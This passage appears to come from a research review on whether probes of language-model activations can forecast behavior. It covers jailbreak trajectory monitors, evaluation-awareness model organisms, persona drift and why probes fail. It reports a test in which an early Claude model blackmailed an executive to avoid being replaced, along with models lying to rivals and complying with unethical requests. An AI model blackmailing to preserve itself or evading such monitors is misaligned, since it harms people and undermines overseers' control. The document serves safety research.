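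These readings all come from the reasoning and the final answer, not from before generation. Prediction is easier from the later ones because less of the outcome is undecided. The ceiling on accuracy also differs from the one derived above, because the probe has to match the majority of the resampled endings rather than the outcome of one reply. A perfect probe would therefore score near 100%, apart from errors in the labels.

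Low base rates can also inflate this accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B chose the wealth-seeking option in only 7.7% of its replies, so at most about 15% of prompts can have a probability above one half. A predictor that always answered "unlikely" would therefore be right on at least about 85% of prompts.

### Detecting a behavior and predicting it

Researchers usually build a direction for a behavior by comparing replies that show it with replies that don't. Kortukov and colleagues argue that this method finds *detection features*, which respond to behavior already in the text. Forecasting requires *prediction features*, which reflect how likely the behavior is before it appears.

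They tested the distinction between detecting a behavior and predicting it by training one probe on activations from the whole reply and another of the same kind on activations from only the final answer, where the behavior was already visible. Both probes did about equally well on final answers. During the reasoning, the probe trained on final answers was much worse than the other probe at predicting the outcome, though the gap was smallest in the last third.

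It is harder to establish whether the model represents the two things separately. A probe trained on reasoning may fail on final answers, or vice versa, only because they differ in style and position in the text.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the prediction probes work. At each step the model wrote ten candidate sentences, a small neural network scored the activation at the end of each, and the system kept the sentence with the highest or lowest predicted probability of the behavior. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally preferred the quick reward in 46% of replies. Keeping the lowest-scoring sentences reduced this to 5%, and keeping the highest-scoring ones raised it to 89%. The network scored each sentence before the model wrote the rest of the reply, so the scores contained information about how the reply would continue. Some candidates may have stated a preference outright,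 and for those the text alone would have been enough to predict the behavior.

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations contain predictive information beyond what is in the text. They trained linear probes to predict how Llama 3.2 3B's answers would be distributed if it continued from a given token in its reasoning. One probe was trained on Llama's own activations, and the other on Gemma 2 2B's activations for the same text. The error, measured by KL divergence (zero when two distributions match), was 0.11 with Llama's activations, 0.19 with Gemma's, and 0.85 when always predicting the most common answer. Gemma's activations therefore contained most of the predictive information, and a smaller part was specific to Llama.

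The test covered only ten problems, and the training and test tokens came from the same reasoning chains. Neighboring tokens usually have similar answer distributions, so the low errors probably overstate how well either probe would do on a new problem.

### Forecasts that reasoning rarely changes

Reasoning seems to matter much less in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), which studied models trained to forecast news events, such as where a court will hold a hearing. For each question, the researchers sampled ten replies from Eternis-Forecaster 32B after it reasoned freely, and ten after they inserted an empty reasoning section and the opening of the answer, so that it had to answer at once.

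The forced answer matched the most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% in two sets of questions from other news sources. The model's stated confidence was also similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the test questions. The token probabilities from a single pass through the model reproduced the distribution of forced answers almost exactly (r = 0.982), so sampling them wasn't necessary.

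Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the test set. Sarfati and colleagues split the questions into thirds by the entropy of the forced answers, which is zero when one answer has all the probability. Reasoning raised accuracy from 54% to 56% in the lowest-entropy third, from 35% to 39% in the middle third, and from 9% to 13% in the highest. Using this entropy and related measures to decide when to skip the reasoning saved 30% to 47% of the tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy.

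A forced answer uses the model's own output layers and changes the text they receive, so it is not a probe reading. But for the smaller Eternis-Forecaster 8B, probes at the end of the prompt, before any generation, also predicted whether the forecast would prove correct, with an AUROC of about 0.76. The probe that Sarfati and colleagues finally chose reads late in the reasoning and had the same AUROC, so waiting for the model to reason did not make it easier to distinguish correct forecasts from wrong ones.

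Even here, individual replies vary a lot. The 8B model's most common answer to a question made up 66% of its ten replies at the lowest temperature tested and 30% at the highest. A forced pass can recover the most likely answer without giving much information about which answer the next reply will contain. The metamodels of He and Jiralerspong directly forecast how much a model's answers will vary.

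### Why the results differ

The two groups disagree partly because they counted different things. Kortukov and colleagues call a prompt uncertain if even one of ten replies differs, while Sarfati and colleagues compare the most common answer with reasoning to the most common answer without it. A prompt whose replies split 70–30 is uncertain by the first measure but can count as settled by the second.

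The tasks also need different amounts of work. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this with five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They read the activation at the colon after "Let's think step by step" and projected it onto a difference-of-means direction for the model's eventual answer. The table shows their results averaged over the five models.

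| Task | Accuracy gained by reasoning (percentage points) | AUROC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is this social behavior acceptable? | −0.2 | 0.996 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 1.2 | 0.996 |
| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 9.4 | 0.91 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 9.7 | 0.75 |

Answers were not consistently easier to predict where reasoning helped less. The forecasts were nearly perfect where reasoning added almost nothing, which fits the idea that the model already has its answer. But sports answers were much easier to predict than logic answers, although reasoning helped about equally on both. Within the logic task, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and had the most predictable answers, with an AUROC of 0.88. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its AUROC was 0.69. It may have been guessing, with answers that varied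 from one sample to the next. Resampling could have tested this, but the experiment used one reply per question.

As with Ashok and May's classification tasks, the high scores may also come from features of the question instead of a decision.

An answer that can be predicted from activations before the response can still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with a version containing a mistake, every model switched its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions tested, even though the forecasts for these questions were near-perfect. The forecasts hold for the reasoning a model would normally write, but they can fail when other text enters the context.

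Larger models seem to settle earlier on questions they can answer from memory. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final choice from the activations of its reasoning so far. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the probes were already accurate near the start of reasoning on MMLU-Redux, a broad test of knowledge. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they began near chance and improved as the reasoning continued. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one of the smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the probe began near chance even on MMLU-Redux and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

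These probes combined activations from many tokens. Linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance, perhaps because no single token carries the answer throughout a long chain of reasoning. A weak result from a single-token probe therefore doesn't show that the answer is still undecided.

For forecasting questions, as for knowledge questions, the model gets its evidence from the prompt and its memory, and reasoning can't supply a missing news report. The behavior tests ask the model to choose between two options it may find about equally acceptable, so small differences in the reasoning can change its choice. This would explain the contrast, but nobody has yet run forced answering and sentence-by-sentence resampling on the same model and prompts.

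### Jailbreaks that look benign at the end of the prompt

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It measures how the activations move between the end of such a prompt and the harmful reply. The models always picked the most likely token, so chance played no part in the results.

Liu and colleagues collected activations from 8,000 benign and 10,000 openly malicious instructions, compressed each to 64 numbers, and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each group. They then measured how far a new activation lies from the center of each group, relative to the group's spread. This is the Mahalanobis distance. In one dimension, if benign activations average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an activation of 16 has a distance of 3. Their score is

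distance from the benign group − distance from the malicious group

so it rises as an activation moves away from ordinary requests and toward harmful ones.

At the end of the prompt, the scores of jailbreaks often overlapped with those of benign prompts. As the models wrote harmful replies, their activations moved toward the malicious group. Vicuna-7B's moved almost at once, while Llama-2-7B's took more than 37 tokens. The monitor averages this score over eight layers and a window of recent tokens, and calls a judge model when the average stays high for three tokens in a row. For most types of attack, the monitor stopped the reply after about 18 to 33 tokens. Using the score without the judge raised the false-positive rate on benign prompts by 18 percentage points.

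When replies are deterministic, the prompt already fixes whether the model will comply. The overlap at the end of the prompt is therefore a limit of this score, and another way of reading the activations could in principle do better. Liu and colleagues fitted their two groups to plain instructions and did not train on whether the model complied with a jailbreak. A probe trained on that outcome might find a difference that the distances miss.

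The later rise in the score is also closer to detection than to prediction, since the model has begun to write the harmful text by then. And the trajectories come only from successful jailbreaks. Testing whether activations at the end of the prompt predict compliance would require comparing them with activations from jailbreaks that the same model refused.

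## Control tests of whether a probe predicts the action or describes the prompt

A probe that seems to predict harmful replies may only be detecting harmful requests, and a high AUROC on a mixed set of prompts doesn't rule this out.

### A probe that detects only the topic

Suppose a model answers 100 prompts about locks and 100 about gardening. A probe has learned only to detect whether a prompt is about locks, so it scores every lock prompt 0.9 and every gardening prompt 0.1.

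| Topic | Harmful replies | Harmless replies | Probe score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks | 55 | 45 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Gardening | 5 | 95 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Both | 60 | 140 | | 0.80 |

Pairing each of the 60 harmful replies with each of the 140 harmless ones gives 8,400 pairs. The probe orders 5,225 of them correctly, in which a harmful reply about locks is compared with a harmless one about gardening. It orders 225 wrongly and ties on the other 2,950. Counting each tie as half correct gives an AUROC of 6,700/8,400, or 0.80. Within either topic every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The probe's accuracy is 75%, only five points above the 70% accuracy of always guessing "harmless".

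More training data of the same kind would not fix this. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied the extreme case, in which two possible targets agree on every training example. In the game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report the true bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same with allies, so labels from ally prompts can't determine which of the two a probe learns.

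Jayabahu used a version of Gemma-2-9B that always lied to rivals, training a probe for the true bit on ally trials and testing it on rival trials. The probe's AUROC was 0.006, meaning it ranked the trials almost perfectly by the prescribed answer, which on rival trials is the reverse of the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, but it also had about twice as many examples.

If the model complies with every harmful prompt in the training set, a probe trained to predict harmful replies may only detect harmful prompts. The set needs to include enough refused harmful prompts to affect the fit.

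### Three readings that did not forecast unsafe actions

In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether three kinds of internal-state reading could warn of unsafe text or actions. Each kind had passed some check of its meaning, but none reliably predicted the unsafe text or actions.

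The first was a direction computed from the difference between Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and a fine-tuned version of it. The direction separated the two models with an AUROC of 1.000. But its score never crossed the alarm threshold, either in 143 contexts read just before the assistant's turn or in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe prefill. A prefill is text that experimenters place at the start of a reply as if the model had written it. With no alarms in 342 cases, the true alarm rate for unsafe prefills is probably below 1%.

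One possible explanation is that the direction captures a shift caused by fine-tuning, and so identifies the fine-tuned model whatever it is about to write. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that training a model on a narrow domain shifts its activations in ways that reveal the domain. However, the zeros depend on the threshold. Unsafe continuations could still have scored higher than safe ones without crossing it, and an AUROC comparing the two groups would show whether they did.

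The second test used probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of unsafe prefills. Predicting behavior is easier there than at the end of an ordinary prompt, because the context already contains the beginning of an unsafe reply. The probes identified the prompt's domain with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for future behavior reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was 5.1 percentage points above always guessing the more common outcome.

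These last two figures are almost the same as those of the invented lock probe, so a probe that detected only the domain could have produced them, though this doesn't prove that the Llama probe did only that. Fomin and colleagues also trained probes on one domain and tested them on another. A probe trained on a single domain can't rely on differences between domains, so it has to learn something that separates outcomes within that domain. They found no gain for five of the six ordered pairs, so whatever these probes learned mostly failed to transfer to the other domain.

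### Emotion directions and blackmail

The third test concerned a proposal from the AI company Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "desperate" and "calm". They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions to get one direction per emotion. They also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text.

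They took some of their readings before the model began its reply. When a user reported taking Tylenol, the projection onto "afraid" at the last token before the reply rose with the dose, although the rest of the prompt stayed almost the same. This is good evidence that the direction reflects more than individual words, but it still reflects the situation in the prompt rather than the model's later action. In another experiment, projections at the same position predicted the emotional tone of the reply's first 20 tokens with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for projections at the end of the user's message. That experiment used only eight prompts, and it measured tone by the reply's own projection, so it did not test whether the readings predict an action.

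Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes a test in which the model manages email at a fictional company. The model learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Steering with the "desperate" direction raised this rate, and steering with the "calm" direction lowered it. Anthropic suggested that developers could monitor such directions as an early warning of misaligned behavior.

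But in the example it gives, the "desperate" projection spiked while the model was reasoning about its deadline and deciding to blackmail the executive. A monitor could still have acted before the email was sent, but it would have been reading activations during the response, not before it. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the directions mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase, not a lasting emotional state, so they are less promising for forecasting behavior several turns ahead.

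Fomin and colleagues tested emotion directions on Gemma-3-27B-IT in a blackmail scenario where the model could act through tools. The projections made sense as emotions. Other open models have similar directions. In *Emotion Vectors in Open-Source LLMs*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found that the main axis of variation tracked how pleasant an emotion is, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models, close to the 0.81 in Claude.

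They then compared two versions of the scenario that were identical up to a certain point. Before that point, the model's activations were indistinguishable, as they had to be, because later text can't change earlier activations. No other reading taken there could have distinguished the versions either. The comparison still helps interpret a high "desperate" score in the shared part. Either version can follow from the situation that score describes, so the score can't predict a difference in behavior that comes from later input.

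Adding directions for cats, weather, sports and geography as controls also made the steering results less convincing. A large enough push in almost any direction can disrupt a model's behavior. If steering with the cat direction also changes the rate of blackmail, then the effect of the "desperate" direction can't all be due to desperation. These tests used a different model, so they don't overturn the steering experiments on Claude.

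### A model that marks when it recognizes a test

Predictions of evaluation awareness are hard to check because a model may recognize that a prompt is a test and behave differently without writing anything about it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026) makes this recognition visible by training Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents. The documents describe a family of models that put the symbol § in their answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training removed most discussion of tests and of the symbol from the model's reasoning.

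How often the symbol appeared depended strongly on what the model was told. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, it appeared in 15% of answers. The rate rose to 62% when the system prompt stated that the conversation was an evaluation, and fell to 0.2% when the prompt stated that it was not.

The experimenters then tested ten linear probes built on the original model, which had never learned about the symbol. Four were directions built from contrasting prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The other six came from passages of reasoning in which the original model did or didn't mention being tested. The probes worked best at the last token before the reasoning. The table gives AUROCs at that token for a direction built from 16 pairs of contrasting prompts and for the best of the ten probes, a difference of means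 from the reasoning passages.

| Prompts | Contrasting prompts | Reasoning passages |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added test cues) | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Triggers (harmful tasks with hints of a test) | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Median | 0.485 | 0.661 |

The four directions from contrasting prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, and all four scored below 0.5 on WildChat. The first word of the prompts can explain the 0.93 on BBH. Every prompt there begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

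The best of the ten probes for evaluation awareness had a median of 0.661, which is weak evidence because an unrelated direction can score that high by chance. The experimenters also scored 12 neutral directions at this position, choosing the layer for each in the same way. The 95th percentile of those scores was 0.692, which is close to the highest of the 12.

Chance may have lowered some of the scores, because each prompt's label came from a single reply. If a set has n prompts, the variance of its overall rate between repeated runs is the average of p(1 − p) divided by n, where p is the probability that a prompt leads to the behavior. Eight repeated runs on 200 prompts from each set therefore give a rough estimate of how much of the variance in the labels is due to chance, which is about a tenth on BBH and perhaps two thirds on EvalAwareBench. A perfect forecaster would probably still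 score much higher than 0.51 on EvalAwareBench.

The direction from the 16 prompt pairs predicted poorly but was useful for steering. Adding it raised the share of WildChat answers with the symbol from 15% to 38%, and steering the other way reduced the share to 1%. *Lagged Coupling* found the opposite, that accurate probes failed at steering.

The experiment shows that existing detectors of evaluation awareness transfer badly to this model. None of the probes was trained to predict the symbol, so a probe trained directly on it might find information that they missed.

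A probe may partly reflect the wording of the contrasting prompts used to build it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, combined six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of announcing ordinary use, and placed each pair around identical tasks. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks were almost parallel (cosine 0.9995), while directions from different wordings were about 68° apart (cosine 0.37). Changing only the description of ordinary use could reverse whether larger Qwen2.5 models appeared more or less aware of being tested than smaller ones.

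### How to test a probe

A probe that reads activations before generation gives every rollout from a prompt the same score, so it can't separate rollouts that turn out differently. Testing for that separation would be the most direct control. The nearest alternative is to compare very similar prompts. Researchers can sample each one many times and check whether, within a topic, the probe gives higher scores to the prompts that lead to the behavior more often.

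To test probes that detect malicious requests, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful part of each request and kept its form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions, but at most 17% after the researchers reworded them without changing their meaning. The same approach would work for a probe that predicts replies if researchers also recorded how the model answers each version.

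A second control is to test the probe on a domain absent from its training data. The probes that Wang and colleagues tested were at least 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the datasets used in training. But a probe on Llama-3.1-70B trained on one set of forbidden questions detected fewer than 1% of the malicious prompts in two other sets. Randomly splitting one dataset can't reveal this failure, because the same phrasing appears in both the training and test data.

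A text-only baseline shows how well a predictor can do without the model's activations. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) combined this baseline with held-out domains. They predicted whether Llama-3-8B would answer factual questions correctly, using either Llama's own activations or those of a separate text model with only 23 million parameters. If Llama is good at science and bad at history, a predictor can catch many of its errors just by recognizing history questions.

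| Training and test questions | Separate text model | Llama's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Same domains | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Different domains | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Both AUROCs fell sharply when the domains changed, but the gap between them doubled. The probe on Llama's activations had therefore learned something that the text model's probe hadn't, and this part transferred better to the new domains. It may not all be specific to Llama, because a larger text model might infer more from the question and narrow the gap.

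Word counts are often too weak a baseline. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe for whether a model is sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics questions beat a word-frequency classifier by 0.11 in AUROC, but it beat a predictor based on the model's entropy, an easily computed measure of its uncertainty, by only 0.033 (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141). Because that interval includes zero, the probe may be no better than the entropy predictor.

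A probe can pass a text-only test without predicting an action. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports probes that predict which capabilities a request requires. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for word counts and sentence embeddings. They had learned more than surface wording, but they still predicted a property of the request.

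Methods that describe activations in words need a similar baseline, because the describing model can guess from its own knowledge. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends running these methods with the activation removed. In its tests, correct explanations of why a model had backtracked mostly repeated keywords near the token whose activation was being read.

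The fourth control is to test unrelated directions, for prediction as well as for steering. They should go through the same search over layers and tokens as the direction of interest, because searching raises the best score of any direction. Keeping one probe fixed also helps when comparing prompts or models. Jayabahu tested 14 system prompts and found that a probe retrained for each one had AUROCs between 0.08 and 1.00 on rival trials. A single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.00, so most of the apparent differences between prompts came from retraining.

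### When describing the situation is enough

A probe that fails these tests can still be a good risk score. In the lock example, someone with time to check half of the replies could check only those about locks and find 55 of the 60 harmful ones. But an operator who used the score to block replies automatically would also block 45 harmless ones, because the probe can't distinguish one lock prompt from another.

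Such a score also depends on the topic and the behavior staying correlated. If further training made the model refuse half of the harmful requests it receives about locks, a probe that detected only the topic could give the same scores as before and so predict too many harmful replies. If an attacker used a conversation about gardening to lead the model to a harmful reply, the probe would give that conversation a low score. Anyone relying on the probe would have to keep measuring how often the model misbehaves on each topic.

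Activations may still contain an advance sign of an action despite the negative results. The Qwen and emotion directions were built from differences between models and between stories, not from examples of what a model did next. Features that detect something in a text may be poor at predicting it, as in the experiments of Kortukov and colleagues. The Llama probes did learn from outcomes. Their weak transfer is evidence against a general signal, but there could still be one that varies by domain. For single replies, probes trained on a model's own successes and failures have beaten text-only baselines. A stronger negative result for unsafe actions would require probes trained on the actions themselves, with enough similar prompts leading to different outcomes for the probes to learn the difference.

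## Simulated conversations that track persona directions across turns

The probes and directions described so far mostly use activations from one prompt to predict one reply. Tracking a direction through a whole conversation can show whether the property it measures lasts long enough to predict behavior several turns later. Several groups have done this for a model's persona, the character it replies as. The default persona is a helpful AI assistant, and persona drift is movement away from it during a conversation.

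Drift can be measured from behavior alone. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by K. Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. System prompts set the personas, and the experimenters attributed the drift to the model's declining attention to those prompts. Lu and colleagues asked whether the default assistant is also a character that a model can drift away from, and examined the model's activations to find out.

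### How the Assistant Axis is built

Lu and colleagues studied three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost, and used another model to write five system prompts for each. They asked the same 240 questions under every prompt, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge model labeled each reply as fully playing the role, playing it while still identifying as an AI, or not playing it.

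For each role, they averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over all tokens of the replies that played it. They did the same for 1,200 replies to the same questions in which the model had no system prompt or an instruction to respond as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference

a = μ_default − μ_roles

where μ_roles is the average of the vectors for fully played roles. A reply with a high projection onto a resembles the default assistant's replies, and one with a low projection resembles role-play.

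The role vectors differ from one another mainly along a direction similar to the axis. Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation in a set of vectors. The first component had bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant lay within 3% of the end of that range. The cosine between this component and the axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer in all three models.

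A single number leaves out much of the variation in activations, since all the persona components together accounted for only 19% to 34% of it on ordinary chat replies. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar contrast between assistant and role-play settings, but uses it only as a measuring scale, not as the single correct direction for the assistant persona.

### Fifteen turns with a simulated user

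To see how the projection changes across turns, Lu and colleagues had a frontier model play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. For each kind, they wrote five characters, such as a graduate student who struggles with perfectionism, and generated 20 topics per character, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns each. They ran the whole set with each of three models as the user (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5). The model under study had no system prompt.

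The average projection drifted slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed in the range of the default assistant. It ended up much lower in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user. But Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because the user asked for particular creative voices, and Llama drifted more in philosophy than in therapy.

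Each point on these curves is an average over all the conversations at that turn, so the curves don't show how predictable a single conversation is. The average could decline steadily because every conversation declines slowly, or because a few more conversations drop suddenly at each turn. An early reading would be much more useful for prediction in the first case. The later points also include only the conversations that lasted that long.

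Real users may cause a different amount of drift than simulated ones. Lu and colleagues told the simulated user that its purpose was "evoking interesting persona behavior", which could make drift more common than in ordinary use. Models that play users can also sound too much like assistants, a problem that *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) examines. Lu and colleagues told the simulated user not to act like an assistant, and a person inspected the transcripts, but they recommend repeating the experiment with human users.

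Coding may also cause more drift than the projections suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. For their main comparison, they copied one 1,242-turn session at 12 points. They asked each copy unrelated questions, such as what its favorite programming language was, then discarded the copy so that the questions could not affect the session. A judge model scored the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). For 17 of 23 models, the average score was at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after meaningless filler of the same length. Drift often appeared by the first point measured and then persisted instead of growing steadily.

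The two findings are compatible because Lu and colleagues measured replies to coding requests, while Ding and colleagues asked mostly personal questions after the coding. A request to fix a bug may elicit the model's usual assistant behavior regardless of the earlier conversation, whereas a question about preferences leaves more room for that conversation to affect the answer. Ding and colleagues measured only behavior, so it is unknown whether the drift they found would have appeared along the Assistant Axis.

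### The latest message and the previous position

Lu and colleagues also tested what determines a reply's position on the axis. They used a small, separate text model to turn each of about 15,000 user messages into a vector, then fitted a linear regression to predict the next reply's position from that vector. The message alone predicted the position with an R² between 0.53 and 0.77, depending on the language model. It hardly predicted the change in position from the previous reply (R² of 0.10).

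The model stayed near the assistant end when users asked for bounded tasks, technical explanations, edits or practical advice. Projections were low after users pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, asked it to describe experiences, requested a specific literary voice, or disclosed emotional distress. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message, and less on its previous position.

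The low R² for changes adds little support for that conclusion, because it would also be low if the earlier position mattered. Suppose first that the latest message completely determines the position, and that the positions of successive replies have a correlation of ρ because conversations tend to stay on one subject. The share of the variance in the change that the latest message can explain is then

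R² = (1 − ρ)/2

This would be 0.5 if successive messages were unrelated, and 0.1 if ρ = 0.8. Suppose instead that each conversation has a fixed position that the messages don't influence. A message about a panic attack would still predict a low projection, because it indicates that the conversation is therapy-like, but it could not predict changes. The same two figures could therefore arise whether messages shift the model's position or only indicate the kind of conversation.

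Adding the previous projection to the regression would help separate these explanations. A stronger test would insert the same message into conversations with different histories and compare the replies.

The message vector is a text-only baseline that predicts the next position well without access to the model's activations, so any pre-generation reading meant to predict drift would have to do better. If the latest message is the main influence, a reading at turn 5 can predict the position at turn 10 only as far as it indicates what the user will be writing by then. Forecasts across more turns would therefore be more limited.

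One of Lu and colleagues' example conversations shows how a user's later messages can make an early reading outdated. The first message told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and the projection started far from the assistant end. Qwen then consistently complied with several unethical requests. When the user turned to ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, the projection rose back into the normal range. The user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, and Qwen refused in half of the rollouts, so a forecast of continued compliance based on the opening turn would have been wrong about half the time.

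### Predicting harmful replies one turn ahead

Lu and colleagues' closest test of a forecast across turns has only two turns. In the first, the model received one of 275 roles and one of ten unrelated questions, giving 2,750 combinations. In the second, the user asked one of 440 harmful questions, for example about strategies for a ransomware attack. Pairing every first turn with every harmful question produced 1.21 million second turns. A judge model then labeled the replies.

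When the average activation of the first reply projected further from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis, a larger share of the second replies that followed tended to be harmful. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52 in size, so a linear prediction from the projection would explain 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful rates.

The design has three strengths as a test of forecasting. The reading was complete before the user asked the harmful question, so it could not have detected that question. The same 440 questions followed every first turn, which removes the uncertainty about what the user will write next. The axis came from role-play in general rather than from replies labeled harmful, so it could not have been overfit to the outcome.

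Random sampling explains little of the remaining variation, because with 440 replies per first turn, the standard error of each harmful rate is at most about 2.4 percentage points. Most of the variation that the projection doesn't explain must come from other differences between the first turns, such as the role. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon produced more harmful replies. The axis measures how far a persona is from the default, so a harmful persona and a harmless one can be at the same distance.

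In this experiment, replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones, while replies far from it sometimes were. A high projection was therefore a fairly good sign that the next reply would be safe, but a low one was only a reason to look more closely. This may not hold for attacks that get harmful answers without changing the persona.

Predicting a rate over 440 questions is much easier than predicting one reply. If r is the correlation with the rate, the rates have a standard deviation of σ, and the average rate is p, then the correlation with a single harmful or harmless outcome is about

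r · σ / √(p(1 − p))

For example, with r = 0.45 and an invented average rate of 20% and standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the correlation for a single reply would be 0.45 × 0.15/0.40, or about 0.17. A monitor in an actual conversation has to predict one reply, so its correlation would be closer to this smaller figure.

The role prompts create the same problem as the lock prompts in the earlier example. The instruction to play a demon was still in the context when the model answered the harmful question, so it could have caused both the low projection and the harmful reply. Someone who read only the role's name might predict the harm as well as the projection does, or better, because the name distinguishes angels from demons. Lu and colleagues did not make that comparison. Their data would allow a further check, because each role has ten first turns with different questions. If the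 projection predicted which of a demon's ten first turns led to more harm, it would provide information that the role's name does not.

The roles also limit how precisely the experiment can estimate the correlation. If the ten first turns for a role behave almost alike, the effective sample size is closer to 275 than to 2,750. The standard error of a correlation of 0.39 would then be about 0.05 instead of 0.016, but the correlation would still be far from zero.

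This is a forecast at horizon 1, from a reading averaged over the model's first reply. Lu and colleagues did not test whether a reading at the last prompt token, before that reply, would predict the second reply equally well. They also did not test longer horizons, users who adapt their requests to the model's answers, or drift that arises without a role prompt. Their longer conversations include examples of such drift, but these were selected cases. In one, Qwen began with hedged answers about its consciousness and ended by encouraging a user's delusions, and the projection fell during the conversation. Estimating how often a fall in the projection precedes harm would also require the conversations in which it fell and no harm followed.

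### Where to read the persona between replies

The same direction may reflect different things in the user's text and in the model's. Beckmann and Butlin tested this on Lu and colleagues' conversation about AI consciousness. They ran Qwen 3 32B normally, then again while keeping its projection near the assistant end when it wrote replies, but not when it processed the user's messages.

On reply tokens, the two runs separated as intended. The normal run drifted away from the assistant, while the other stayed close. On user tokens, the two runs' projections onto the axis were nearly identical throughout the conversation, regardless of the persona in which the model had just replied. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses this axis to represent the user during the user's turn.

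The user-simulator study built a direction for the user's role from dialogues and found that it points away, though only modestly, from most traits typical of assistants, such as being accommodating or rational. A low projection on a user's message may therefore reflect only that a user is speaking.

If the persona is missing from the user's tokens, the model needs some other way to resume it in the next reply. In their second experiment, Beckmann and Butlin tested whether the model recovers the persona from the keys and values stored for its earlier replies. They had Qwen read a conversation in which the persona had already drifted. They then shifted the stored keys and values along the Assistant Axis by roughly 15% in layers 32 to 47, but only for tokens in the model's past replies. They left the text of the conversation unchanged.

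When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited model called itself a language model every time. A judge model also scored answers to 12 other questions, each asked ten times, from 0 (fully the assistant) to 9 (fully the drifted persona). The edit lowered the average score from 5.5 to 2.1. Because the score did not reach zero, some of the persona may have come from the text or from entries that the edit left unchanged.

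This result complicates Lu and colleagues' conclusion about the latest message. The model answered the same question differently after the same text, depending on the stored activations of its past replies. "Who are you?" may be unusually sensitive to history because it leaves the persona open, unlike a request for a checklist. Both experiments used one model and one kind of conversation, and Beckmann and Butlin call them preliminary.

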